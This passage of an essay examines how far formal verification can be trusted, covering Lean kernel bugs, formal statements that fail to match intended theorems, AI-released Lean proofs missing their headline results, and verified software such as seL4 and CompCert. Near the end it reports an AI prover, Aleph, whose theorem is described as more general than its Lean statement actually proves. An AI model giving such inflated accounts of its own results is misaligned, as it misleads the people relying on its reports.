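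Mario Carneiro has been working for several years on a proof for lean4lean. The proof did not yet cover inductive types when Kumar published his disproof, and de Moura says completing that part would have exposed the bug. This is a reason both to value such proofs and to check exactly what each one covers.

### How much trust remains

Every checker needs some trust, even one that has itself been checked, so DeMillo and Lipton are right that formal verification cannot abolish doubt. But each successive check leaves less to examine. A reader who doubts 17 million lines of proof can examine a kernel instead. A reader who doubts the kernel can examine three things that are the same for every proof: the theorem about con-leche, the set theory it assumes, and the chance that several compilers and machines all fail in the same way.

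Trust in a referee also has no final foundation, because an editor chooses the referee on the strength of earlier work that other referees judged. More importantly, the referee has to read each new paper carefully enough. Nobody has measured error rates that would allow an exact comparison of the two methods. But the known kernel bugs took deliberate effort to exploit, whereas a referee can miss an error by skipping a passage that looks routine. On the narrow question of whether a conclusion follows, an exported proof that several current checkers accept, including a verified one, deserves more trust than a referee's favourable report.

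A referee's mistake usually affects one paper and the work that relies on it, while a kernel bug could affect any proof the kernel has accepted. DeMillo and Lipton's "Single Point of Collapse" fairly describes that danger. The remedy is to fix the kernel and recheck everything. Rechecking takes minutes for a library the size of Mathlib but is harder for the largest AI-generated proofs. De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the biggest projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

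## Whether the formal statement says what people think it says

Better kernels and faster rechecking do not help if a formal theorem doesn't say what people meant, because a kernel is given only the formal statement and not the intended meaning. Somebody could write out the intended meaning in Lean too and have a program compare the two versions, but the second version might also be wrong, so eventually a reader has to compare formal text with the idea it is meant to express.

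Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes the specification "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A proof that the program meets the specification would be correct, and any kernel would accept it. The programmer can rule this program out by adding that the output must have the same items as the input. But if this means only that the same numbers occur in both lists, a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The specification has to require that each number occur equally often in both.

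That is enough for plain numbers, since a given collection of numbers has only one sorted order. It may not be enough for customer records sorted by surname, because two customers called Smith could come out in either order. Whether that matters depends on what the users want, which nobody can learn from the program or the specification.

### How mathematical statements go wrong

A definition may include objects nobody had in mind, as Euler's did with picture frames and Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem did with zero. DeMillo and Lipton recall program verifiers of the 1980s whose axioms for set theory were either inconsistent or false once there was an empty set. People easily forget such cases because the examples they picture rarely include an empty set or list.

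Conventions can also mislead. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib assigns values where mathematicians would say none exist. For instance, it sets 1/0 equal to 0. This is convenient and harmless to anyone who knows about it, but it makes "some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" a theorem in Lean, though a mathematician would call it false.

A theorem is automatically true if nothing satisfies its assumptions. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI system formalizes it and mistakenly adds the assumption that the even number is prime. The only even prime is 2, so no number greater than 2 meets the assumptions, and the proof takes a line or two.

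Finally, a theorem may be named after a famous result that it does not actually state. *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a full Lean formalization of a condition equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, with no missing proofs. Michael Rothgang replied by quoting a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. A theorem about that placeholder would not establish anything about the real zeta function.

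A false formal statement can mislead people even though no sound kernel will accept a proof of it, because the kernel will accept a disproof. An AI system asked to settle Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem could refute it with 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and a careless company might then announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

### The value of zeta at 1

The Riemann Hypothesis nearly had this problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the zeta function was built in Mathlib. The function has no value at s = 1, where the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but Lean requires one. The construction subtracts 1/(1 − s), which becomes 1/0 at s = 1, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. What remains is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Programmers call this a junk value, meaning a by-product of the construction that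 nobody chose for its meaning.

Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis was that every zero of the function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It did not exclude s = 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem with this. If the junk value there had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false whether or not Riemann was right.

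Because the value is −0.977, the first version was correct by luck. Mathlib's definition now explicitly excludes s = 1, and Artificial Wasteland gives a Lean proof that the definitions with and without the exclusion are equivalent. The repair therefore didn't change what the statement implies, but readers can now see that the statement is right without working out a junk value.

Loeffler is an expert in both Lean and number theory, but his first statement of the field's most famous problem needed a correction. Other people found the flaw by reading one sentence, before anyone had a proof. A similar mistake in the middle of a long argument would have been much harder to find.

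### What the counts for OpenAI's papers mean

About 38 of Buzzard's 290 papers, or 13 percent, are OpenAI papers whose Lean code does not state the main theorem. Xena gives the example of a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, without restrictions on dimension or characteristic. The headline theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls it an impressive achievement. theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates spaces to algebraic structures, has the same problem.

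A Lean theorem can be faithful to Corollary 5.4, so these files are not mistranslations. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalizations. Readers make the mistake when they learn that a paper "comes with Lean code" and assume that a kernel has checked its main result.

Other published figures for the same release look inconsistent with 290:

| Figure | What it counts | Date in 2026 |
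|---|---|---|
| 162 of 722 papers (22%) | Papers whose main result Lean has checked | 8 October |
| 42% of 372 problems (about 156) | Problems with a complete Lean certificate | 10 October |
| About 45% of 722 papers (about 325) | Papers with some Lean code | 12 November |
| 290 | "Theorems" with Lean code | 12 November |

The October figures come from Actu Alt Plus's *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). These are consistent, since 162 papers could easily cover about 156 problems. Both November figures are Buzzard's, and they are higher partly because they include code that proves only part of a paper. The collection had probably grown as well, since OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formalizations as it obtained them.

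The gap between 290 and about 325 remains. OpenAI grouped its papers into 372 numbered families, one for each problem, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, marks Lean code by family. Buzzard refers to the paper on Lech's conjecture as number 194, which looks like a family number. If his 290 theorems are families, they could well contain about 325 papers. This would explain all four figures, but no published account confirms it.

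None of them is a count of theorems whose statements somebody has compared with the original problem. Nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

### How often AI systems get statements wrong

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how often current AI systems mistranslate research mathematics into formal statements. Buzzard's 13 percent measures missing theorems, so it could be higher or lower than the rate of mistranslations. The survey *From Solvers to Research* warns that a translation can change the meaning of a statement and still compile, or even have a proof. It describes FormalAlign, a model that scores how well a formal statement matches its source. Such a score could save reviewers time, but it does not establish that the two mean the same thing.

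The number of statements that need such a check is growing quickly. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, spans 42 repositories, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*. Lean's kernel has accepted the formalizations without gaps, but Google DeepMind sensibly labels the statements' faithfulness "experimental" and says people still need to verify it.

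Experts could get a first estimate of how many formal statements are unfaithful by picking 50 at random from a release and comparing each with the original problem. Even if they found no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 6 percent, because at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no errors about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Among 290 theorems, that would mean about 17 unfaithful statements. This margin is wide, but running the kernel more times would not provide any estimate of the rate.

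### Agreeing on the statement in advance

People with no stake in a proof can write and review the formal statement before the proof exists. Nobody can then adjust the statement to fit what they managed to prove. Such adjustment was part of what De Millo and colleagues disliked about program specifications. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis met this standard. In December 2025, eleven months before Alpöge's release, Elliot Glazer remarked on the Lean users' forum that people had already scrutinised the definition thoroughly.

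Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public collection of formal statements, does the same for many other open problems. The Lean project's benchmark, lean-eval, does too, but mostly for problems with known solutions. Contributors write each problem statement once and reviewers examine it. A submission then counts as a solution only if the comparator tool accepts it. One careful review of the statement can therefore cover every later attempt, including thousands by AI systems.

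Rute (2025) warns in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that an agreed statement may still be wrong. A statement is also harder to check when it needs definitions that Mathlib lacks. Joseph Myers pointed out in the same discussion that Formal Conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of supporting material outside Mathlib. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, relies on more than 10,000 such lines. Anyone reading that much code will be tempted to skip the parts that look routine, as referees do.

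### Comparing the proved theorem with the agreed one

Tools such as comparator need a trusted statement to compare the proved theorem with. For Alpöge's proof, volunteers wrote a file that contained only the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and imported nothing except Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that his theorem matched this statement when checked with two independent tools, comparator and the comparison mode of con-leche.

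The meaning of a statement also depends on the library that defines its terms. If someone had altered Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, the same line of Lean would have stated a different theorem. Sutherland therefore confirmed that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

Sernau's shorter version of the proof uses a different release of Mathlib. Sutherland found that some lower-level definitions differed between the two releases and noted that he had not formally checked that they were equivalent. These differences leave little room for doubt, since the top-level definitions are the same. Artificial Wasteland also proved 32 theorems about the statements, and Lean accepts all of them under both releases.

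A comparison is only as reliable as the file used as the standard. The Lean file for Lech's conjecture is in a folder of OpenAI's own challenge files for comparator. A successful comparison with that file would confirm that the code proves Corollary 5.4, which no one has disputed.

Writers can make such a mismatch easy to spot. *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) puts its definitions and its six formal statements in four files that import only Mathlib, with the proofs deliberately left open. It also lists the extra assumption behind each theorem, such as that a particular computer search returns "true". Readers can then learn what the Lean code establishes without reading the proofs.

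### Proving what ought to follow

People can test a formal statement much as they test a program, by working out what should follow if the statement is right and proving that it does. Artificial Wasteland removes conditions from the statements in Alpöge's release and proves what goes wrong without them. For example, if the Riemann Hypothesis were stated without excluding trivial zeros, s = −2 would be a counterexample.

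This is most useful for the release's three statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions, which Alpöge's project supplied itself. One of them concerns zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. It would be false if it also covered zeros with real part 0, though "strictly" could pass for a technicality. One Dirichlet *L*-function is ζ(s)(1 − 2⁻ˢ), whose second factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1. This happens at every whole-number multiple of 2πi/log 2, including s = 0, and all these points have real part 0.

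The proof of a theorem is sometimes evidence that its statement is right. Axiom Math's classification of the finite simple groups uses Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. Buzzard reports that the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. In his view, by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

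He has a good reason. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list, which includes the Monster, the largest sporadic group. If a faulty definition had replaced the Monster with another group, the list would be missing a real simple group, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would not accept any proof of it.

This test would not catch a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every group with an even number of elements, the "classification" would follow from the odd-order theorem, which was formalized in 2012. To rule out that kind of mistake, someone could prove that the entry for the Monster describes a single group with the known number of elements, and do the same for the other sporadic groups.

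### Proving independent versions equivalent

When two teams formalize the same idea separately and then prove their versions equivalent, a misreading will survive only if both teams made it. Teams do not always do this, even for famous problems. Loeffler and Stoll wrote a Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis but did not attempt to prove it equivalent to the earlier one by Gomes and Kontorovich.

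The proof of equivalence must not use the theorem itself. In logic, any two true statements are equivalent, so Lean would now accept a proof that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. An equivalence is informative only if its proof would work for someone who did not know whether either statement was true. Artificial Wasteland's proofs pass this test because they use Mathlib and nothing from Alpöge's archive.

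The two versions also need different writers. If the same AI model writes both, the second may repeat the first one's misreading, and a proof that the two are equivalent will then make a single mistake look like independent agreement.

### Whether review moves to the statement

Fukui argues that with kernels checking proofs, deciding what the formal statement should say "is now the real review". This describes the Riemann Hypothesis case well. Sernau tells readers to examine the statements and the list of axioms, about twenty lines in total. Nobody needs to check the definitions used only inside the proof, because the five final statements do not mention them. The conclusion would still follow even if Claude gave some object there a strange definition or a misleading name. DeMillo and Lipton's worry about AI-written definitions therefore applies only to definitions the final statement depends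 on.

Formal statements of most theorems are harder to check than those of well-known conjectures. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow compared a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture with a claim that Lean has validated some lemma in a preprint. He thought the second was considerably harder to assess, even with an honest and helpful author, because an ordinary referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem matched the one in the paper. He suggested setting that problem aside for now. Less than a year later, OpenAI's release gave mathematicians hundreds of formal statements at once.

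The claim applies least well when an AI system develops a new theory and its own definitions appear in the theorem. Readers then have no established idea to compare the definitions with, so the definitions cannot misrepresent one. But a definition may still have no examples, or only trivial ones, and the accompanying paper may make the concept sound grander than it is.

Machines can help with much of this. An AI system could be required to prove that the definition has an interesting example, that it excludes something it should, and that it agrees with older concepts wherever both apply. None of these proofs would show that the concept is worth having. Mathematicians usually learn that by working with a definition and noticing where it is awkward, as they did for about a century with polyhedra. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described is slow, but it is still the best available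 test of whether a concept is worth having.

Some libraries are growing too quickly for the demanding human review that Mathlib requires. Lean Pool, which collects Lean projects, relies instead on automatic style checkers and the judgment of AI models. It grew from 129 projects to 406, with 14.9 million lines of Lean, and it builds on Tau Ceti. The kernel still checks the proofs, so the main risk is a bad definition, which would affect the meaning of every later statement that used it. An AI reviewer might well notice a bad definition, but without measured error rates it is hard to know how much to rely on AI review.

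People could review such definitions themselves. The ones Buzzard identified in Tau Ceti make up only about 2 percent of the imported code, but their 5,600 lines would fill more than 100 printed pages, which is longer than many of the papers that referees already struggle to check. The work is easier to justify for a definition that many theorems share, because experts need to examine it only once.

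## Whether formal verification works for real programs

A program's specification needs the same careful reading as a theorem's formal statement. Programs also keep changing, run on machines that nobody has verified, and have users who care about things no specification mentions. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought such differences would defeat formal verification. In 1979 they forecast that nobody would ever verify a large working system, and that verification, "no matter how obtained", would not play the part in software engineering that proofs play in mathematics. In 2009 Asperti and colleagues reprinted the second forecast beneath a remark, which they credited to the physicist Samuel Langley, that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. By then people had begun to verify substantial working systems, but the comparison was a little hasty, because programmers still release nearly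 all software without a proof that it is correct.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the computer, so one mistake in it can undermine every program that runs on it. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel whose designers moved as much as they could into ordinary programs. Its verified code is about 10,000 lines, mostly written in C.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team verified the microkernel with the proof assistant Isabelle. They worked with an abstract specification of what each operation must do, a more detailed design, and the C code. They proved that the C code does only what the design allows and that the design does only what the specification allows, so the C code always behaves as specified.

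The team finished this proof in July 2009. Later proofs showed that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Others showed that a properly configured kernel stops one program from altering or learning another's data without permission. By 2014 the proofs and specifications totaled 480,000 lines, about 48 for every line of the kernel.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took 20.5, including 9 spent on general tools and libraries. The total cost was $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues note that this is cheap for high-security software, where a common rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for a less demanding certification. But at $362 per line, a product with ten million lines would cost $3.6 billion, which helps explain why so few companies have done the same.

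Before the team began the main proof about the kernel's C code, student projects and an effort to port the kernel to another processor had exposed 16 defects in that code. The proof exposed another 144. Most were slips, such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The kernel was new and had few users, so these counts are a poor guide to how many defects remain in mature software.

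The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of code or assumption that the proof left out, including the code that starts the machine. This is the project's own account, but a bug in the verified part of such a well-known system would be hard to keep secret.

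### The CompCert compiler

A correct program can still misbehave if the compiler translates it wrongly. CompCert is a C compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof. Its creator, Leroy, said in a 2011 talk, *Verifying a compiler*, that the proof had taken 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) summarises CompCert's correctness theorem. If CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without "undefined behaviour", the compiled version has the same observable behaviour as the original. Undefined behaviour covers actions for which the C standard prescribes no result, such as reading past the end of an array, so the theorem does not protect against such mistakes in the original program.

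The condition that compilation succeeds matters too, because a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem. In a comment on *Trust, But Verify*, Regehr's blog post about testing CompCert, someone who is apparently a CompCert developer wrote that random tests had exposed "nasty missing cases" in which the compiler stopped. Such failures are annoying, but much safer than a wrong translation.

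### What people found when they looked for bugs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one result differed from the others, the compiler that produced that version probably had a bug.

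"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 bugs reported over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC produced code in which 1 was greater than 255.

CompCert also had wrong-code bugs. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1, and the compiled version gave the wrong answer. This bug and five like it were in the unverified code that prepares a C program for the verified part of the compiler. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, caught the oversized numbers.

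CompCert's main developer then extended the verified part, partly in response to these reports. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations by the new version and found none. They had found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers, which rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert's proof covers those stages. The tests were limited because Csmith's programs contained no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers.

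In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and follows a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages get lost or machines fail. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, but none were in the proved protocols, even though they searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have had many protocol bugs.

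| Verified software | Faults | Location |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6 | Unverified code that prepares a program for the proved part |
| CompCert | 2 | Incomplete description of a processor |
| Three distributed systems | 11 | Code that connects the proved part to networks, disks and clients |
| Three distributed systems | 3 | Verification tools |
| Three distributed systems | 2 | Specifications |

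The faults in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the operating system and the network. Verdi relied on one call to the operating system returning a client's whole message. Sometimes the call returned only part of it, and the server crashed. Chapar relied on the network delivering each message exactly once, so a duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. A proof can be valid and still not protect against such faults if it rests on a false assumption.

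IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once, so a server that made the same bank transfer twice could have met it. One fault in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs if the operating system interrupted them at the wrong moment.

Most of these faults were in a few hundred lines of connecting code, so they are easier to look for. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing those lines, and it can detect 13 of the 16 faults.

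Later bugs in CompCert fit the same pattern. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions a rarely used instruction that the compiler printed with its parts in the wrong order, and two instructions whose formal descriptions left out some of their effects. Specifications and assumptions can also contradict each other. De Moura says that Veil, a verification tool built on Lean, exposed an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier verification of the Rabia protocol.

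In a message to a system safety mailing list titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would give different methods the same resources and see which produced the most reliable software. Neither study did that, so neither can establish that proof is the best use of a given budget. The compiler results still offer some evidence for proof, because GCC and LLVM had far more users than CompCert and presumably far more work behind them. But GCC and LLVM also do more to speed up programs, which leaves more room for bugs.

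Results also depend on whether people verified a design or the code itself. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis, a company that sells testing, describes bugs in production software based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. Programmers wrote that software by hand, so they could have misunderstood the specification or added features it did not cover. Verdi's developers proved their Raft code correct, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in it.

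### How programs differ from theorems

A theorem stays proved, while programmers may change a program every week. In 1979 Maurer argued that a change to one subroutine would leave most of a verification untouched, and De Millo and colleagues replied that programs are not so well behaved. Experience with seL4 supports both sides:

| Change to seL4 | Work on the change | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
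| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | A day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| New kind of permission for replying to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The small changes behaved as Maurer expected. The new permission took a lot of work because it broke several of the proof's invariants, which are facts that must stay true the whole time the kernel runs. The team had to find new invariants and prove that the rest of the kernel preserved them.

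Programs also have requirements that nobody has written down. Asperti and colleagues recall Maurer's answer that a correctness proof has a formal step, from program to specification, and an informal one, from specification to what people want. Neither is any use without the other. This is right, but someone still has to do the informal step. seL4's developers still test verified code to check whether the specification describes what they intended.

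seL4's functional specification, for example, does not limit how long an operation may take. When the team analysed the kernel's timing, they found that some operations could in theory delay everything else for about a second, which is far too long for a system that controls machinery. One remedy was a new scheduling method, which took nine person-months to verify. After the repairs, the longest possible delay in responding to an interrupt was 481 microseconds, although some of the changes had not yet been verified.

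Verification can also discourage people from making a program faster. The verified version of seL4's fastest message-passing code took 227 processor cycles, while an unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the speed gain did not always justify the work.

CompCert has the same problem, because every new optimisation needs a proof. Framatome, which builds safety systems for nuclear power plants, ran into this when using CompCert. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, found that Framatome's programs copy many small pieces of data, which CompCert translated inefficiently. The code that did this translation was unproved, so Berard and Kreckel did not want to complicate it further. They wrote a proved replacement and added a step that merges neighbouring copies,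 with a proved checker examining each merge. These changes made the compiled programs faster and reduced the amount of code that people have to trust.

Finally, programs run on hardware and communicate with other software. The proof of seL4 still assumes that some low-level code is correct and that the processor works. People could prove the low-level code correct too, but they can only test the processor, because a proof about a chip's description can't establish that the physical chip matches it.

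AI systems have removed much of the labour of proof. Anthropic's system wrote 13 million lines of Lean about Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, about 27 times as many lines as in seL4's proofs and specifications. Lines in Lean and Isabelle are not equivalent, and the mathematics was known, but 20 person-years of work is no longer a good reason to leave a small kernel unverified. AI systems can also repair proofs after a change. De Moura describes a reorganisation of Mathlib in which Claude Code changed more than 10,000 lines. Mathlib is a library of mathematics, but repairing proofs about programs is a similar task of finding what broke and proving it again.

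AI systems cannot remove the other differences in the same way. They can draft a specification, ask about unusual cases and test their assumptions about a network. But somebody still has to decide whether a one-second delay is acceptable, and a real network may do things that nobody assumed.

### Verified programs that AI systems wrote

The zlib conversion mentioned earlier is a good example of how much and how little a theorem can establish. The theorem that de Moura displays is:

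`ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (ZlibEncode.compress data level) = .ok data`

The theorem guarantees that if the program compresses data and then decompresses the result, it recovers the original. But the theorem covers only files that the program compressed itself. It would still be true if the program used a private format that no other software could read, although compatibility is a large part of zlib's value. It also places no limits on what the decompressor does with a damaged file or one crafted by an attacker. The program passed zlib's test suite, and such tests can detect incompatibility, but only on the files they include.

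The compiled program also depends on software that the theorem doesn't cover. Trail of Bits found that the compiled version of one of Lean's text functions did not match its logical definition. A verified program that used this function could have behaved incorrectly despite its proof, because the proof would have been about the definition and not the compiled version that users ran.

De Moura also describes Radix, a small programming language that ten AI agents built in a weekend, with none of the code written by him. It has about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 fully proved theorems. Some of these show that five optimisations preserve a program's behaviour, much as CompCert's proof does for C. Radix is far simpler than C, so comparing that weekend with CompCert's four person-years isn't fair, but it suggests how quickly such work now goes when one person can choose the requirements.

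Another of his examples avoids much of the difficulty of writing a specification. He wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree, a branching data structure. He asked an AI system for a version that would use memory differently and a proof that both versions always give the same result. The system produced 70 lines of code and proof. The simple version served as the specification, so a reader has to understand only three lines. This works well for optimisation, but any mistake in the simple version will carry over to the optimised one.

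Production code is harder to verify. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a process for verifying cryptographic software written in Rust. The tools Aeneas and Hax translate the Rust into Lean. People write a specification, people and AI systems prove that the translated code meets it, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs. Klaus and colleagues applied this process to eight pieces of code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, two projects that help a computer prove to others that it ran a program correctly.

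One piece of code combines two values of a polynomial, f(x) and f(−x), using a number β. Any polynomial splits into even and odd powers, so we can write f(x) = E(x²) + x·O(x²). Adding and subtracting the two values gives f(x) + f(−x) = 2E(x²) and f(x) − f(−x) = 2x·O(x²). The specification asks for E(x²) + β·O(x²), and the code computes

[f(x) + f(−x) + β(f(x) − f(−x))/x] / 2,

which is the same thing. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p. Klaus and colleagues proved that the code gives the right answer and that none of its 13 operations overflows a 64-bit number, provided that the inputs are less than p and p² is less than 2⁶⁴.

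This theorem is about a simplified rewrite of the production function, because Aeneas could not translate the original. Klaus and colleagues describe the two versions as equivalent, but the pipeline could not prove this without a translation of the original. The original could therefore still contain bugs, as the code around the verified distributed systems did.

An AI system called Aleph proved two theorems about another function, which takes up to three limits and returns the smallest. One theorem shows that the result never exceeds a fixed maximum. The other is described as showing the same for a second limit, but its Lean statement covers only the case where the optional third limit is absent. The general claim looks true from the code, but a reader who relied on the description would wrongly think Aleph had proved it.

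In May, four of the six theorems about the Hax version of this function still had placeholders instead of proofs. Runtime Verification, the company behind the work, lists all six as complete in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, but for the version that Aeneas translated.

Klaus and colleagues found that AI provers handled routine reasoning well but did not find loop invariants, facts that stay true each time a program repeats a step. People also had to direct the proof about polynomials. Aleph's proofs date from February 2026, and AI systems have since proved far harder theorems, so invariants are probably much less of an obstacle now. High scores on mathematical benchmarks are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Aleph reportedly solved 99.4 percent of PutnamBench, a set of competition problems, but each problem comes with its statement already written.

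People also had to choose what to assume about outside software. Klaus and colleagues call this a design decision rather than a problem of finding a proof, so a stronger prover would not settle it. Most of the bugs in the verified distributed systems came from these assumptions.

### How most software earns trust

Programmers mostly rely on tests, code review, and seeing what happens when people use the program. They also rely on the compiler's type checking, a modest form of machine-checked proof that covers every possible run of a program. Rust's compiler goes further and rules out many memory errors, so Runtime Verification does not prove those properties again. Asperti and colleagues quote a description of more precise types as work that programmers can take on gradually. If type checking counts as verification, then verification plays a larger role in ordinary programming than De Millo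 and colleagues expected, although the properties it proves are much weaker than full correctness.

Fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, finds cases that a programmer would not think to test. Its main weakness is that it needs an automatic way to detect errors, and a slightly wrong answer is harder to detect than a crash. Csmith's users solved this by comparing results from different compilers, and they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result. Most programs can't be checked this way because no other programs are supposed to behave identically to them.

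Companies often release a new version to a small share of users, watch for failures, and withdraw it if there are too many. Suppose that 1 percent of users run the new version 100,000 times on the first day. If it fails once in 10,000 runs, the company can expect about ten failures and will almost certainly notice. If it fails once in ten million runs, there is a 99 percent chance that the company sees no failures that day. After the full release, with ten million runs a day, it will fail about once a day. That may be acceptable in a photo editor, whose makers can send out a fix, but not in software that shuts down a reactor.

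Wide use of a program is somewhat like a community's acceptance of a theorem. When many people rely on the program, the absence of complaints is evidence that it works. Use also tests things that a proof leaves out, such as whether the program is fast enough and does what people wanted. But mathematicians who accept a theorem are supposed to have examined the argument or to trust others who have, while people who use a program usually see only its results.

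Programmers also tend to use the same parts of a compiler. Yang and colleagues describe a compiler's "comfort zone" of ordinary code, outside which programmers can encounter bugs quite often. Users don't always report the bugs they find. Yang and colleagues quote a remark that software companies commonly get around compiler bugs by turning off optimisation for one or two files. This gets the company's product working but leaves the bug in the compiler for other users.

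Ordinary use is an especially poor way to find bugs that an attacker could exploit. Suppose a function fails for only one of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers. If users tried a billion random pairs a day, they would need about 50 million years on average to find the failing pair. An attacker who can read the code may find it in an afternoon and use it every time. Runtime Verification argues that AI has made this problem worse because attackers can now try ideas faster than people can review code. The company sells verification, but its argument is sound. Defenders can also use the same AI systems to look for bugs first.

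### Which programs deserve a full proof

Full proof makes most sense for a small, slowly changing program that many others depend on and whose job people can state exactly. Failure should also be serious enough to justify the work. Kernels, compilers and cryptographic routines often meet these conditions.

Framatome's reactor software meets them unusually well. Engineers draw a diagram that connects standard blocks, such as one that adds two signals. A program turns the diagram into C. A separately written program then confirms that every block and connection in the C code matches the diagram and that the blocks run in a valid order. CompCert compiles the C into machine code. The diagram is the specification, and the engineers who understand the reactor can read it. Framatome's industry still requires tests of the finished system, which is sensible because a correct translation preserves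 any mistakes in the diagram.

For larger systems, Runtime Verification recommends proving a critical core and testing the rest. Its typical pilot project takes two engineers four to eight weeks, and the first pilot usually covers a single function or small module. These are a vendor's figures for paying customers, and they include the time spent agreeing on a specification. Verification still takes people's time even when AI systems write some of the proofs.

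Proving selected properties of a program is often more worthwhile than proving it fully correct. Amazon's developers proved that the validator for Cedar, a language for access-control rules, is sound, which roughly means that rules that pass it will not cause certain errors later. De Moura reports that the proof took 18 person-days. A proof that a file reader never crashes on a malformed file would likewise be useful even to people who disagree about what else it should do.

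As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more programs will be worth verifying in full, but only if someone can specify them. A complete specification of the French railway's payroll, with its more than 3,000 pay rates, might be as long as the program and contain as many mistakes. The railway could still ask for a proof that net pay and deductions always add up to gross pay, and that only authorised staff can change a rate. The people who negotiated the rates would have to check that each one matches what the railway and its employees agreed on.

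## Which mixes of checking and review can keep up with the volume

A railway can have people check 3,000 pay rates one at a time, but mathematicians and programmers now receive far more AI-generated work than that, and a single item can take hours to read. A good validation method therefore has to catch errors and use little expert time per result.

### How much there is to check

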